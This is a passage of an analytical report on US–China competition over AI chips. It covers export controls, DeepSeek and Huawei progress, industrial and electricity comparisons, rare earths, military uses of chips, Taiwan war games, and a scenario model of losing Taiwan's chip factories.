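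China has made some progress since the failed R2 run. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had completed the post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from most of its data, and usually takes much less compute than the first stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but still struggling to train them.

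The next test will be DeepSeek's V5. The company plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as its main training chip in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that his company was already training its next model on chips it had designed. He expected computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

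### Efficiency under scarcity

Scarcity can also push developers to get more out of each chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that with a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory to store what it has already read. The memory saving is especially useful in a country short of HBM.

It is hard to say how much of this work happened because of export controls. DeepSeek's paper attributes the work to the large amount of computation needed to process long texts, which is a problem for American developers too. DeepSeek also published its methods, so companies with many more chips can use them.

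### Studies with comparison groups

Jin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the controls from general growth in AI. They studied projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, around the dates of the October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 export rules and the August 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project in order to change it. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity. These comparisons should remove any change that affected all software, or all Chinese programmers, equally.

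After the policy dates, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one. Jin and colleagues consider this consistent with Chinese developers turning to open models that they cannot lose access to.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not know where the programmers were, so they assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the Chinese group probably includes most of the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. Important AI releases also occurred in the five weeks after some of the dates. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek's V3 came out 24 days after the December 2024 rule.

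Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on saving compute and memory grew faster than American research after 2022. But they compared the number of papers rather than their share of each country's AI research. Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, which could produce the same result without any shift towards efficiency.

*Mapping US–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to compare fields in which Chinese and American technology had separated with fields in which it had not. Chinese companies in the separated fields filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This suggests that separation encourages domestic invention but hurts company performance. Most of the data predate the controls on AI chips.

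*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American companies that had supplied newly restricted Chinese firms with those that had not. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and did not find replacement customers. Controls can therefore leave the leading side with less money for research too, although Nvidia has had no trouble selling its chips elsewhere during the AI boom.

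### Orders for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese chip designers have gained many customers under the controls. Deng reports a TrendForce forecast that independent designers such as Huawei and Cambricon will increase their share of China's AI server market from 46% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. TrendForce also expects the share of chips that internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%, and the share of foreign chips to fall from 34% to 21%. Liu reports in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before the launch of V4.

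Chinese policy, as well as American policy, shifted demand toward Chinese chips. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) attributes Cambricon's record profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to a surge in demand after Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. A company may choose Huawei because it cannot buy from Nvidia, because its own government disapproves of doing so, or for both reasons, and market share figures do not show which.

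The results of Chinese chipmakers are no clearer. SMIC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123% higher than a year earlier, and 91% of its revenue came from Chinese customers, according to Ma. But its revenue grew by only about a third, while TSMC's grew by about 40%. Booming worldwide demand, rather than export controls, could explain most of SMIC's growth. The same is true of CXMT, whose revenue rose sevenfold while memory prices were rising worldwide.

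Shares in three Chinese chip designers fell on the day the November 2026 rule took effect, Zheng reports. Enflame fell by 20%, MetaX by 15% and Moore Threads by 8%. The rule's restrictions on renting chips should bring these companies more customers, but its changes for foundries make it harder to have their chips made. Chinese factories have little room for the extra orders. SMIC was using 97.3% of its capacity, and the chairman of Hua Hong said his company could not fill at least half of its orders. SMIC needs 16 to 24 months to obtain new machines, and often longer.

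Bans on Nvidia's chips therefore bring Huawei customers, but bans on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many of them it can supply.

### The case that controls preserve the lead

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that computing power is the one large American advantage. He sees Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls work, because China needs far more chips than it can make. He calculates that getting three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre larger than any operating in late 2025.

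Selling chips to China could greatly change the balance between the two sides. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies bought 20% of the computing power Nvidia makes in 2026, they would gain 4.6 million H100-equivalents and everyone else would lose as much. Nvidia would still outproduce Huawei by about 26 to 1, but the American side's advantage in new chips available would be only about 3.4 to 1. With m = 1 in the contest function, its chance of winning would fall from 96% to 77%.

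This calculation leaves out chips that China smuggles, rents or buys under licence today, so it exaggerates the difference. It also counts all of Nvidia's other customers as part of the American side. But it shows that a lead in making chips gives an advantage in using them only if the leader or its government refuses to sell.

Even if China eventually makes its own chips, supporters of controls can argue that it will have less computing power than if it had kept buying from Nvidia at the old rate. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. China's old share of Nvidia's output, a fifth, would be about 20 million even if that output stopped growing after 2028.

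### The case that controls speed up substitution

Critics think the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to pursue technological self-reliance, which their government had made a national priority years before October 2022. China's internet companies had still preferred Nvidia's faster chips and better software. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they gave Huawei orders, money and technical advice. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia, called the controls "a failure" and said they had strengthened his Chinese competitors.

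On this view, the number of chips China has in 2026 or 2030 matters less than which technology its developers learn to use. Reuters reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks to prepare for V4 before its release. If popular open models come to run best on Huawei's chips, customers in other countries may want those chips. The United States would then lose both its market in China and its ability to threaten to cut off supplies.

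China's Commerce Ministry raised a different objection to the November 2026 rule, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting global supply chains. It also threatened countermeasures.

Industry observers quoted by Ma go further than Huang and say China's substitution of domestic chips for foreign ones is irreversible, whether the United States tightens or loosens its controls. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that controls backfire. If China will replace foreign chips in any case, the controls no longer drive the substitution, and lifting them would not stop it. Both views can be true only if the controls started a substitution that now continues without them.

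McGuire disputes that Beijing really wants to do without American chips. He thinks it blocked the H20 to win permission to buy better ones, and the approval of the H200 fits that explanation. But Beijing may instead have blocked the H20 to guarantee customers for Huawei, even if that slowed China's AI development.

### What would have happened without controls

Neither side can observe a China that faced no controls, and no other country is similar enough in size, talent and ambition to serve as a comparison. The clearest effect is on the supply of chips, because Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's best products, could afford them and could not legally import them. The effect on AI models is much less certain, partly because the October 2022 rule came less than eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which changed how much every developer spent on chips.

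Export controls may have helped or hurt Huawei. Without them, it would have had fewer Chinese customers for its AI chips, but the chips might have been much better. Huawei could have kept using TSMC, which was making 5 nm chips for it in 2020, and bought as much foreign HBM as it could afford.

Another way to test the claim is to compare parts of the Chinese chip industry that face different restrictions. China is close to the leading companies in packaging, where it can still buy much of the equipment abroad, and far behind in lithography, where it cannot. This difference probably overstates how much the controls hold China back. The United States and its allies restricted lithography equipment because it was so hard to replace, so China would probably be further behind in lithography than in packaging even if it could buy every machine it wanted.

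The short lag of Chinese models is weak evidence against the importance of chips, because Chinese developers still had H800s, H20s, rented chips and Huawei chips containing many foreign parts until late 2026. They may have far less of this supply in 2027, when the HBM stockpile is gone and the new limits on renting apply. That year will be a better test, although tighter measures against distillation will also affect the result.

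## International comparisons: factories, electricity and weapons

The country with the larger industrial base does not always win a technology race. China's industrial base is the largest in the world by most measures, yet American companies have the best AI models and Taiwan makes the best chips.

China accounts for nearly 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output and the United States for about 12%, according to *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. SCSP took these figures from the economist Richard Baldwin. The other figures in the table come from the energy research group Ember, national electricity statistics, the International Federation of Robotics, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

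| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, gross output | Nearly 35% | About 12% |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 10,000 TWh | 4,400 TWh |
| New generating capacity, 2024 | 430 GW | 50 GW |
| Share of new industrial robots, 2023 | 51% | 7% |
| Share of merchant ships built, by tonnage, 2024 | More than half | About 0.1% |

China processes 90% of the world's rare earths and makes more steel than all other countries combined, according to the CSIS report *Tech Edge* (Girishankar, 2026). SCSP (2023) put China ahead in commercial drones. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that China made 40% of the world's mature-node chips in 2025, up from about 17% in 2015. These chips, made with older processes, control motors, sensors and power supplies.

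Gross output somewhat exaggerates China's lead. It counts the steel in a car when the mill sells it and again when the carmaker sells the car. Value added avoids this by subtracting what each factory pays for its inputs. National totals also don't show how uneven Chinese industry is. According to Chinese state-affiliated sources cited by SCSP, only 37% of manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalisation in 2022, and 4% were at the leading edge.

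### Why the rankings disagree

Several organisations rank countries by technological strength, and they reach different results mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's Hamilton Index | Value added in ten industries, 2022 | China |
| Belfer Center index | Weighted scores in five technologies, mostly 2023 | United States, in all five |
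| SCSP | Expert ratings of one technology at a time | Depends on the technology |
| ASPI | Highly cited research papers, 2021–2025 | China, in 69 of 74 fields |

*The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), totals the value added in ten industries, from basic metals to software. ITIF is a think tank that favours an active American industrial policy. China leads in seven of the ten industries, but its overall lead is small because the United States is far ahead in the largest one, IT and information services. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of industries. Its last column adds Taiwan, whose share is calculated from ITIF's other figures where ITIF does not state it.

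| Industries counted | China | United States | United States and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 24.9% | 22.3% | About 24% |
| All except IT services | Nearly 29% | About 19% | About 21% |
| Computers and electronics | 24.9% | 22.7% | 32.3% |
| IT services | 9.3% | 36.1% | About 36% |

Counting Taiwan on the American side almost eliminates China's lead over the United States. In computers and electronics, the industry that includes chips, it puts China clearly behind. The data end in 2022, before most of the boom in AI chips.

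The ten industries made up 11.6% of the world economy in both 1995 and 2022. ITIF argues from this that countries compete for a fixed total, but the total grew because the world economy more than tripled in dollar terms. American output in these industries roughly tripled on average, even though the United States lost market share.

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 25 countries. It gives semiconductors 35% of the weight, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%. Europe's combined score is about half the American score and two thirds of the Chinese score, which implies that China's score is about three quarters of the American one.

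Within each technology they weight several components, which they call pillars. Multiplying the two weights gives each pillar's share of the whole index.

| Pillar | How the index measures it | Share of the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and tools | Market share | 11.4% |
| Computing power | Number of ranked supercomputers | 3.75% |
| Chip manufacturing | Share of world factory capacity, all kinds of chip | 3.5% |
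| Chipmaking equipment | Market share | 2.6% |

Giving design more than three times the weight of manufacturing helps the United States, which dominates design. China has the most factory capacity, so swapping the two weights would help it. Neither pillar measures AI chip output. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that supercomputer rankings leave out much of the computing power used for AI, and say they lacked comparable data for most countries.

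Even with perfect data, the index could not test whether one input decides a race. AI chips have a weight of 3.75%, so a country that owned every AI chip in the world would gain at most 3.75 points out of 100 over a country with none. Adding up scores also implies that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but a country that lacks a lithography machine cannot replace it by publishing more research papers.

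SCSP relies more on judgement. For each technology, it rates both countries from 1 to 5 on measures of innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government support, then decides how much weight to give each measure. It gives no overall score because that would require assuming how important each category is. The five-point scale also obscures the size of large gaps, since leads of 5 to 1 and 25 to 1 can both appear as 5 against 1.

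SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) puts China ahead in robotics, and the United States ahead in biotechnology and slightly ahead in quantum technology. In small nuclear reactors, the United States leads in innovation and China in the capacity to build them. SCSP's *Semiconductors* (2025) puts the United States ahead in chips with high confidence, and SCSP is equally confident that China leads in advanced manufacturing.

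The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) counts the most cited 10% of research papers. In its 2026 update, China overtook the United States in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, although the best language models are still American. China also ranks first in research on aircraft engines, but an expert quoted in *Nature*'s *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* says these engines show that influential papers need not lead to engineering skill or commercial success. ASPI describes its count as a guide to future strength rather than present capability.

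### Whether a broad industrial base leads to better chips

*Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a 2025 chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, makes the strongest case that a broad industrial base eventually gives a country an advantage. It argues that progress in one industry speeds up progress in related ones. BYD, for instance, began by making phone batteries and used that experience to become a leading maker of electric cars. Demand for electric cars then helped improve batteries and the laser sensors used in self-driving systems.

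The commission built its case largely on industries in which China has done well, while Girishankar looks at some in which it has struggled. China still has no certified commercial jet engine in service and cannot compete in high-end machine tools, although its government has given both priority for years. Jet engines depend on decades of cooperation between specialised suppliers and on strict certification, and Girishankar puts lithography in the same group.

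Taiwan shows that a country can lead in chips without a broad industrial base. Nearly two thirds of its output in ITIF's ten industries comes from computers and electronics. It buys its lithography machines from the Netherlands and sells most of its advanced chips to American companies, so it relies on its partners for the industries it lacks. China has to build more of the supply chain itself because export controls restrict what it can buy.

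Breadth appears to be helping China with chipmaking equipment other than lithography machines. Rhodium Group reports that sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew at an annual rate of 36% over seven quarters from mid-2024, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank by 3% a year. Foreign companies still had about three quarters of the Chinese market. If all Chinese and foreign suppliers followed these trends, Chinese companies would have about half of the market in a little over three years. But a fab needs every kind of machine, so lithography would still limit China's chip production.

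### How many chips a gigawatt can run

China's industrial strength affects AI most directly through the electricity needed to run chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip including the network and other processors. If cooling and power losses add a fifth, each chip needs about 2.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can run about 460,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

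Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's rack to do the same computing. A gigawatt of Huawei hardware therefore provides only as much computing power as about 425,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The next table applies these ratios to the production estimates for 2026. It also shows how much electricity supply grew in 2024, converted to average power. Supply growth is a better guide than new capacity because most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which do not run all the time.

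| Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Power needed | Growth in electricity supply, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese makers | 1.1 million | 2.6 GW | 71 GW in China |
| Nvidia | 23 million | 22 GW | 15 GW in the United States |
| All non-Chinese makers | 44 million | 42 GW | |

Rhodium Group concludes that China has enough electricity to power its AI chips but cannot make enough of them. One year's growth in China's electricity supply could power 27 times as many AI chips as China makes in 2026. In Rhodium Group's most optimistic case for Huawei's logic dies in 2027, there would be enough for 6 million Ascend chips, which would need only about 11 gigawatts. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power data centres equivalent to 280 gigawatts of American hardware, or about 110 gigawatts after allowing for less efficient Chinese chips.

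China can also afford to use less energy-efficient chips. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Blackwell chip uses about $1,500 of electricity a year, while Huawei hardware with the same computing power would use about $3,900. The difference is small compared with the roughly $40,000 price of a new Blackwell chip. The extra power use matters more abroad, where customers may not be able to get that power at any price.

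In the United States, power is the tighter limit. Companies wait years for grid connections, permits and equipment such as gas turbines. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. The table overstates the American shortage, because many of the chips go to other countries and Nvidia's newest generation does more work per watt. Some developers also build their own power plants.

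A power shortage would reduce the American lead but probably not end it. If the United States could supply only 15 gigawatts to new AI chips each year, it could still run about 14 times as much new computing power as China produces. If AI got only a third of that electricity, the ratio would be about five to one, not counting data centres in allied countries. During such a shortage, American companies would gain little from making more chips, while China could use each additional chip immediately.

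Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee that Chinese AI developers lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Cheap electricity and more Chinese chips would help only developers that can afford data centres.

### Rare earths

China can also use its industrial base to cut off supplies that its rivals need, such as rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Magnets made with one of these metals, neodymium, are used in chipmaking machines and in the motors of electric cars and robots. Most of these magnets also need a little dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both.

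In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade many products made outside China if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1% of the product's materials. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule everywhere, but thinks selective enforcement could be enough to influence other governments. As part of a trade truce that November, China postponed the rule for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies.

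The truce is evidence that control over materials gives China bargaining power, but it did not stop the United States from restricting rented computing power a year later. The MATCH Act is a bill that would press allies to stop servicing controlled chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group suggests that if Congress passes it, China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which the makers of those machines need.

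A shortage of a material used in small quantities can delay a much larger industry. Germanium, for example, is used in the glass fibres that carry data between AI chips. China produces about 79% of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2023. The United States, Canada and Belgium also produce germanium, but only in small amounts.

China will probably keep much of its leverage over rare earth buyers until at least 2030, even though buyers can stockpile and other countries have deposits. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. Chinese factories also buy more than half of the world's magnet-making rare earths, so it is hard for a foreign refinery to find enough customers. Governments could help by guaranteeing purchases or minimum prices.

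China's hold on rare earths could slow the production of American AI chips, but it would not give China better chips. Its main value in an AI race may be to deter new export controls or get existing ones relaxed.

### Old and new chips in war

Military strength depends on both older and advanced chips. Missiles, drones, radios and vehicles mostly use older chips, which armed forces need in large numbers and of reliable quality. Intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning can draw on frontier models, which need advanced AI chips.

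Russia's war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on the military use of older chips. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and communications systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign components, many of them ordinary commercial chips. In 2025 RUSI estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. It also reported that 60 to 80% of one common type of Ukrainian attack drone failed to reach their targets, so armies need large numbers of them.

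In early 2024, NATO estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. Even so, Russia gained ground slowly and did not break through. As in the Second World War, high output helps most in a long war of attrition.

China's large share of mature-node chips is probably not very important for drones, because they need relatively few chips. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If each contained 50 chips, an illustrative figure, they would need 225 million, or less than 0.05% of the integrated circuits China made that year. Batteries, motors and magnets are more likely to run short, and China dominates their production too. The danger for the United States is that its defence industry has come to rely on Chinese mature-node chips, according to Girishankar.

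A country's civilian factories do not automatically give it good weapons. The US-China Commission reports that bureaucracy and weak incentives at state-owned defence companies have long slowed Chinese weapons development. Beijing is trying to fix this by drawing more civilian companies into military work.

For frontier models, the evidence comes from individual tasks rather than the outcomes of wars. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an American army unit using Maven, a targeting system that includes AI, could match the efficiency of a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000 people with about 20. Much of Maven's AI at the time was image recognition and other specialised tools, which need far less computing power than frontier models. Better software and communications also helped reduce the number of people needed.

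Cyber operations depend more directly on the best models. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws at scale without human help. The wide gap between Kimi K3 and American models in government hacking tests suggests that the United States has an advantage in cyber operations. That advantage may be brief, because Rhodium Group expects China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months. A few months could still be enough for a country to find many flaws in a rival's systems and fix those in its own.

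Cyberattacks have not yet decided a major war. About an hour before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of them used by the Ukrainian military, but it still failed to take Kyiv. That attack did not rely on frontier AI, so it is weak evidence of what newer models could do.

Armed forces also need only a small part of a country's computing power for many of these tasks. One percent of Huawei's production in 2026 would equal about 8,800 H100s, enough to run many copies of an existing model. China's chip shortage is therefore more likely to hold back its military by delaying better models than by leaving it without chips to run existing ones.

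## Scenarios and war games: what happens if Taiwan's factories are lost

Most of the advanced chip capacity credited to the American side is in Taiwan, about 100 miles from China. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic production at 62%, based on 2024 capacity. The American side depends on Taiwan even more for AI chips, because the other 38% includes Samsung and Intel factories that make few of them. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC was ramping up its newest process, 2 nm, only in Taiwan.

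### How production could stop

China could shut down Taiwan's fabs by blockading the island, without striking any of them. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, generates roughly half of its electricity from natural gas and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of gas, so a blockade could cut the power. Even a brief power failure can ruin wafers that have already spent weeks in production. A blockade would also stop Japanese silicon and chemicals from reaching the fabs and finished chips from leaving Taiwan.

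Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to bring cyberattacks, severed undersea cables and missile strikes on military targets close to the fabs. Engineers may refuse to work during a siege. Taiwan or the United States might wreck the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to wreck them.

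Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if a blockade left the fabs idle but intact. Replacing destroyed fabs would take years.

If China captured the fabs intact, it probably could not run the advanced ones for long. EUV machines need regular servicing and spare parts from ASML, other machines need American and Japanese parts, and some of the chemicals spoil within months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. The fabs also need engineers to constantly adjust hundreds of production steps to keep yields up, and many might flee or refuse to cooperate. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

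China would still gain something from capturing the fabs. Its engineers could take the EUV machines apart, and the prototype in Shenzhen already contains parts from old ASML machines. Taiwan's older fabs, which don't use EUV, would also be easier to keep running with Chinese equipment. If Taiwan instead accepted unification peacefully, the fabs and their staff might remain in place, but Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington could extend its export controls to the island.

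### War games

In a war game, players command each side's forces, and rules based on weapons data and past battles determine the results. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published two large games about Taiwan.

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023, describes a war game of a Chinese landing on Taiwan, which CSIS ran 24 times. In most scenarios, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. American casualties in three weeks were about half those of 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Task & Purpose. China also lost heavily. When CSIS assumed Taiwan would fight alone, China won.

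CSIS's *Lights Out?* (July 2025) covers 26 runs of a war game in which China blockades Taiwan in 2028. China's actions ranged from coast guard inspections of merchant ships to attacks on American and Japanese forces. Energy was Taiwan's weak point. Taiwan News reports that the blockade was likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Chinese losses were often greater, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025).

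In these games, the American side wins if Taiwan stays autonomous, whether or not its fabs survive. CSIS expects the war to devastate Taiwan's economy even if the invasion fails, so the American side could win and still lose most of its AI chip production.

The share of runs that one side wins depends on which scenarios CSIS chose, so it is not that side's probability of winning a real war. If CSIS had added ten runs in which Japan refused the use of its bases, the American side would probably have won a smaller share, although nothing in the world would have changed. Adding runs also doesn't average out an error that affects all of them, as would happen if the rules overestimate how well China's untested forces would fight. The games also don't estimate how likely China is to attack.

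War games are useful for showing which assumptions change the result, such as whether the United States intervenes, and they can also reveal shortages. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American forces quickly ran out of long-range missiles in the invasion game. Bloomberg Economics thinks China's greater industrial output would favour it in a long war over Taiwan, because it could replace ships and missiles faster than the United States.

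The US military's own war games use secret data on weapons that CSIS lacks, but outsiders can't examine and challenge their assumptions as they can with the CSIS games.

### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long war between the United States and China, and a year-long blockade of Taiwan without a war. The table shows the change in GDP in the first year.

| Economy | War | Blockade |
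|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The model combines the effects of lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets, and has factories cut production in proportion to the chips they lose. In the blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and output of products with older chips, such as cars, falls by 30%. The drops are larger in the war scenario, at 75% and 65% outside China, because fighting also disrupts shipping and China stops exporting its own chips.

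These assumptions largely determine the results. In an earlier version from January 2024, Bloomberg Economics assumed that a war would cut production of advanced electronics by 85%. Stockpiles could soften the shock, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of GDP. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. The American figure leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of rare earth magnets, and the model may understate how far AI stocks would fall.

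The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed how far the effects of losing one shipping route can spread. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that a crisis over Taiwan would be much worse. In Bloomberg Economics' model, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does, but that doesn't necessarily mean it would lose more AI computing power.

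### The AI race without Taiwan

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion of Taiwan could give China the advantage in AI, because American companies would lose their supply of chips while Chinese companies could keep making their own.

Suppose Taiwan's fabs stop at the end of 2026 and nobody outside China finishes an AI chip for three years. Epoch AI's figures imply that non-Chinese companies make about 44 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If their output doubled every year up to 2026 and chips last five years, about 85 million H100-equivalents are in use when production stops. As before, the calculation counts all of them as American.

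China makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 0.8 million without the Ascend 910C, which often contains TSMC dies. The table assumes that the smaller figure doubles every year and that China starts with 3 million H100-equivalents in use, including imported chips.

| Year | American side's output (millions) | China's output (millions) | American side's chips in use at year-end (millions) | China's chips in use at year-end (millions) | American lead in chips in use |
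|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44 | 0.8 | 85 | 3 | 28 times |
| 2027 | 0 | 1.6 | 83 | 4.6 | 18 times |
| 2028 | 0 | 3.2 | 77 | 7.8 | 10 times |
| 2029 | 0 | 6.4 | 66 | 14 | 5 times |

China immediately leads in production, but after three years the American side still has five times as much computing power as China. China overtakes the American side only in 2031, when the last American chips wear out. With m = 1 in the contest function, the American side's chance of winning falls from 97% to 82% by the end of 2029.

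The result depends heavily on how long chips last. If they last only three years, the American side has none left at the end of 2029. In a shortage, however, companies would probably keep old chips running as long as they worked.

Other assumptions favour China. Factories in Arizona and South Korea might keep making some AI chips. If a tenth of the 2026 output survived, the American side would still make more than China in 2027 and 2028. A war would also cut Chinese factories off from foreign machines and parts, so their output might not double every year.

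The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore right about new chips but too pessimistic about the first few years. If AI is about to speed up its own development, the chips already in American data centres could decide the race before the loss of Taiwan's factories mattered much. In a race that lasts a decade, the side that rebuilds or expands its factories faster may win.

If the American side's output had continued to double, it would have had about 680 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, ten times as many as in the table. Even while it kept its lead, its AI models would probably improve much more slowly than in peacetime.

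### The silicon shield

Taiwan's chip factories may also make a war less likely. The journalist Craig Addison called them a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. China would damage its own economy if it stopped their production, and the United States has a strong reason to defend them. Bloomberg Economics estimates that even a blockade would cost China 8.9% of its GDP, which supports the first point.

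Export controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" because China has less to lose if it already cannot buy Taiwan's best chips. Chinese customers provided only 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If the fabs stopped, the American side would lose far more AI computing power than China would, and this difference grows as the gap in chip output widens. A Chinese leader who expected AI to decide the balance of power might therefore accept a deep recession to slow the United States down.

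Countries have considered attacks for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. It did not attack.

A war to stop American AI would make sense only if Beijing thought it would work in time. The calculation above suggests a war would slow American AI only gradually, because the chips already installed would keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage, such as a cyberattack on an AI project, would be relatively easy. Delaying a rival this way would take far fewer resources than invading Taiwan.

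Bloomberg Economics considers a move towards formal independence, not chips, the most likely trigger for war. It thinks Beijing still considers an all-out attack too risky. But outsiders have little evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh chips in such a decision. The long peace does not show that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack, since that peace began decades before Taiwan led the world in chipmaking.

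Building fabs in the United States would strengthen deterrence by reducing what China would gain from stopping Taiwan's production, but it would also weaken deterrence by giving the United States less reason to defend the island.

### Rebuilding in the United States

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories and added a tax credit. TSMC was awarded up to $6.6 billion of the subsidies for Arizona. It now plans to invest $265 billion there, including $100 billion announced in July 2026, so the grant would cover about 2.5% of the cost. Demand from American customers and the threat of tariffs probably influence TSMC's decision to invest more than the grant does.

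| Arizona fab | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing machines; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Under construction; machines due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Preparing the site in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not specified | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |

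*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third and fourth fabs. AMD plans to make server processors in Arizona at 2 nm, and later products on A14, the next generation (AMD, 2026). 张 reports that TSMC is also considering a site in Texas.

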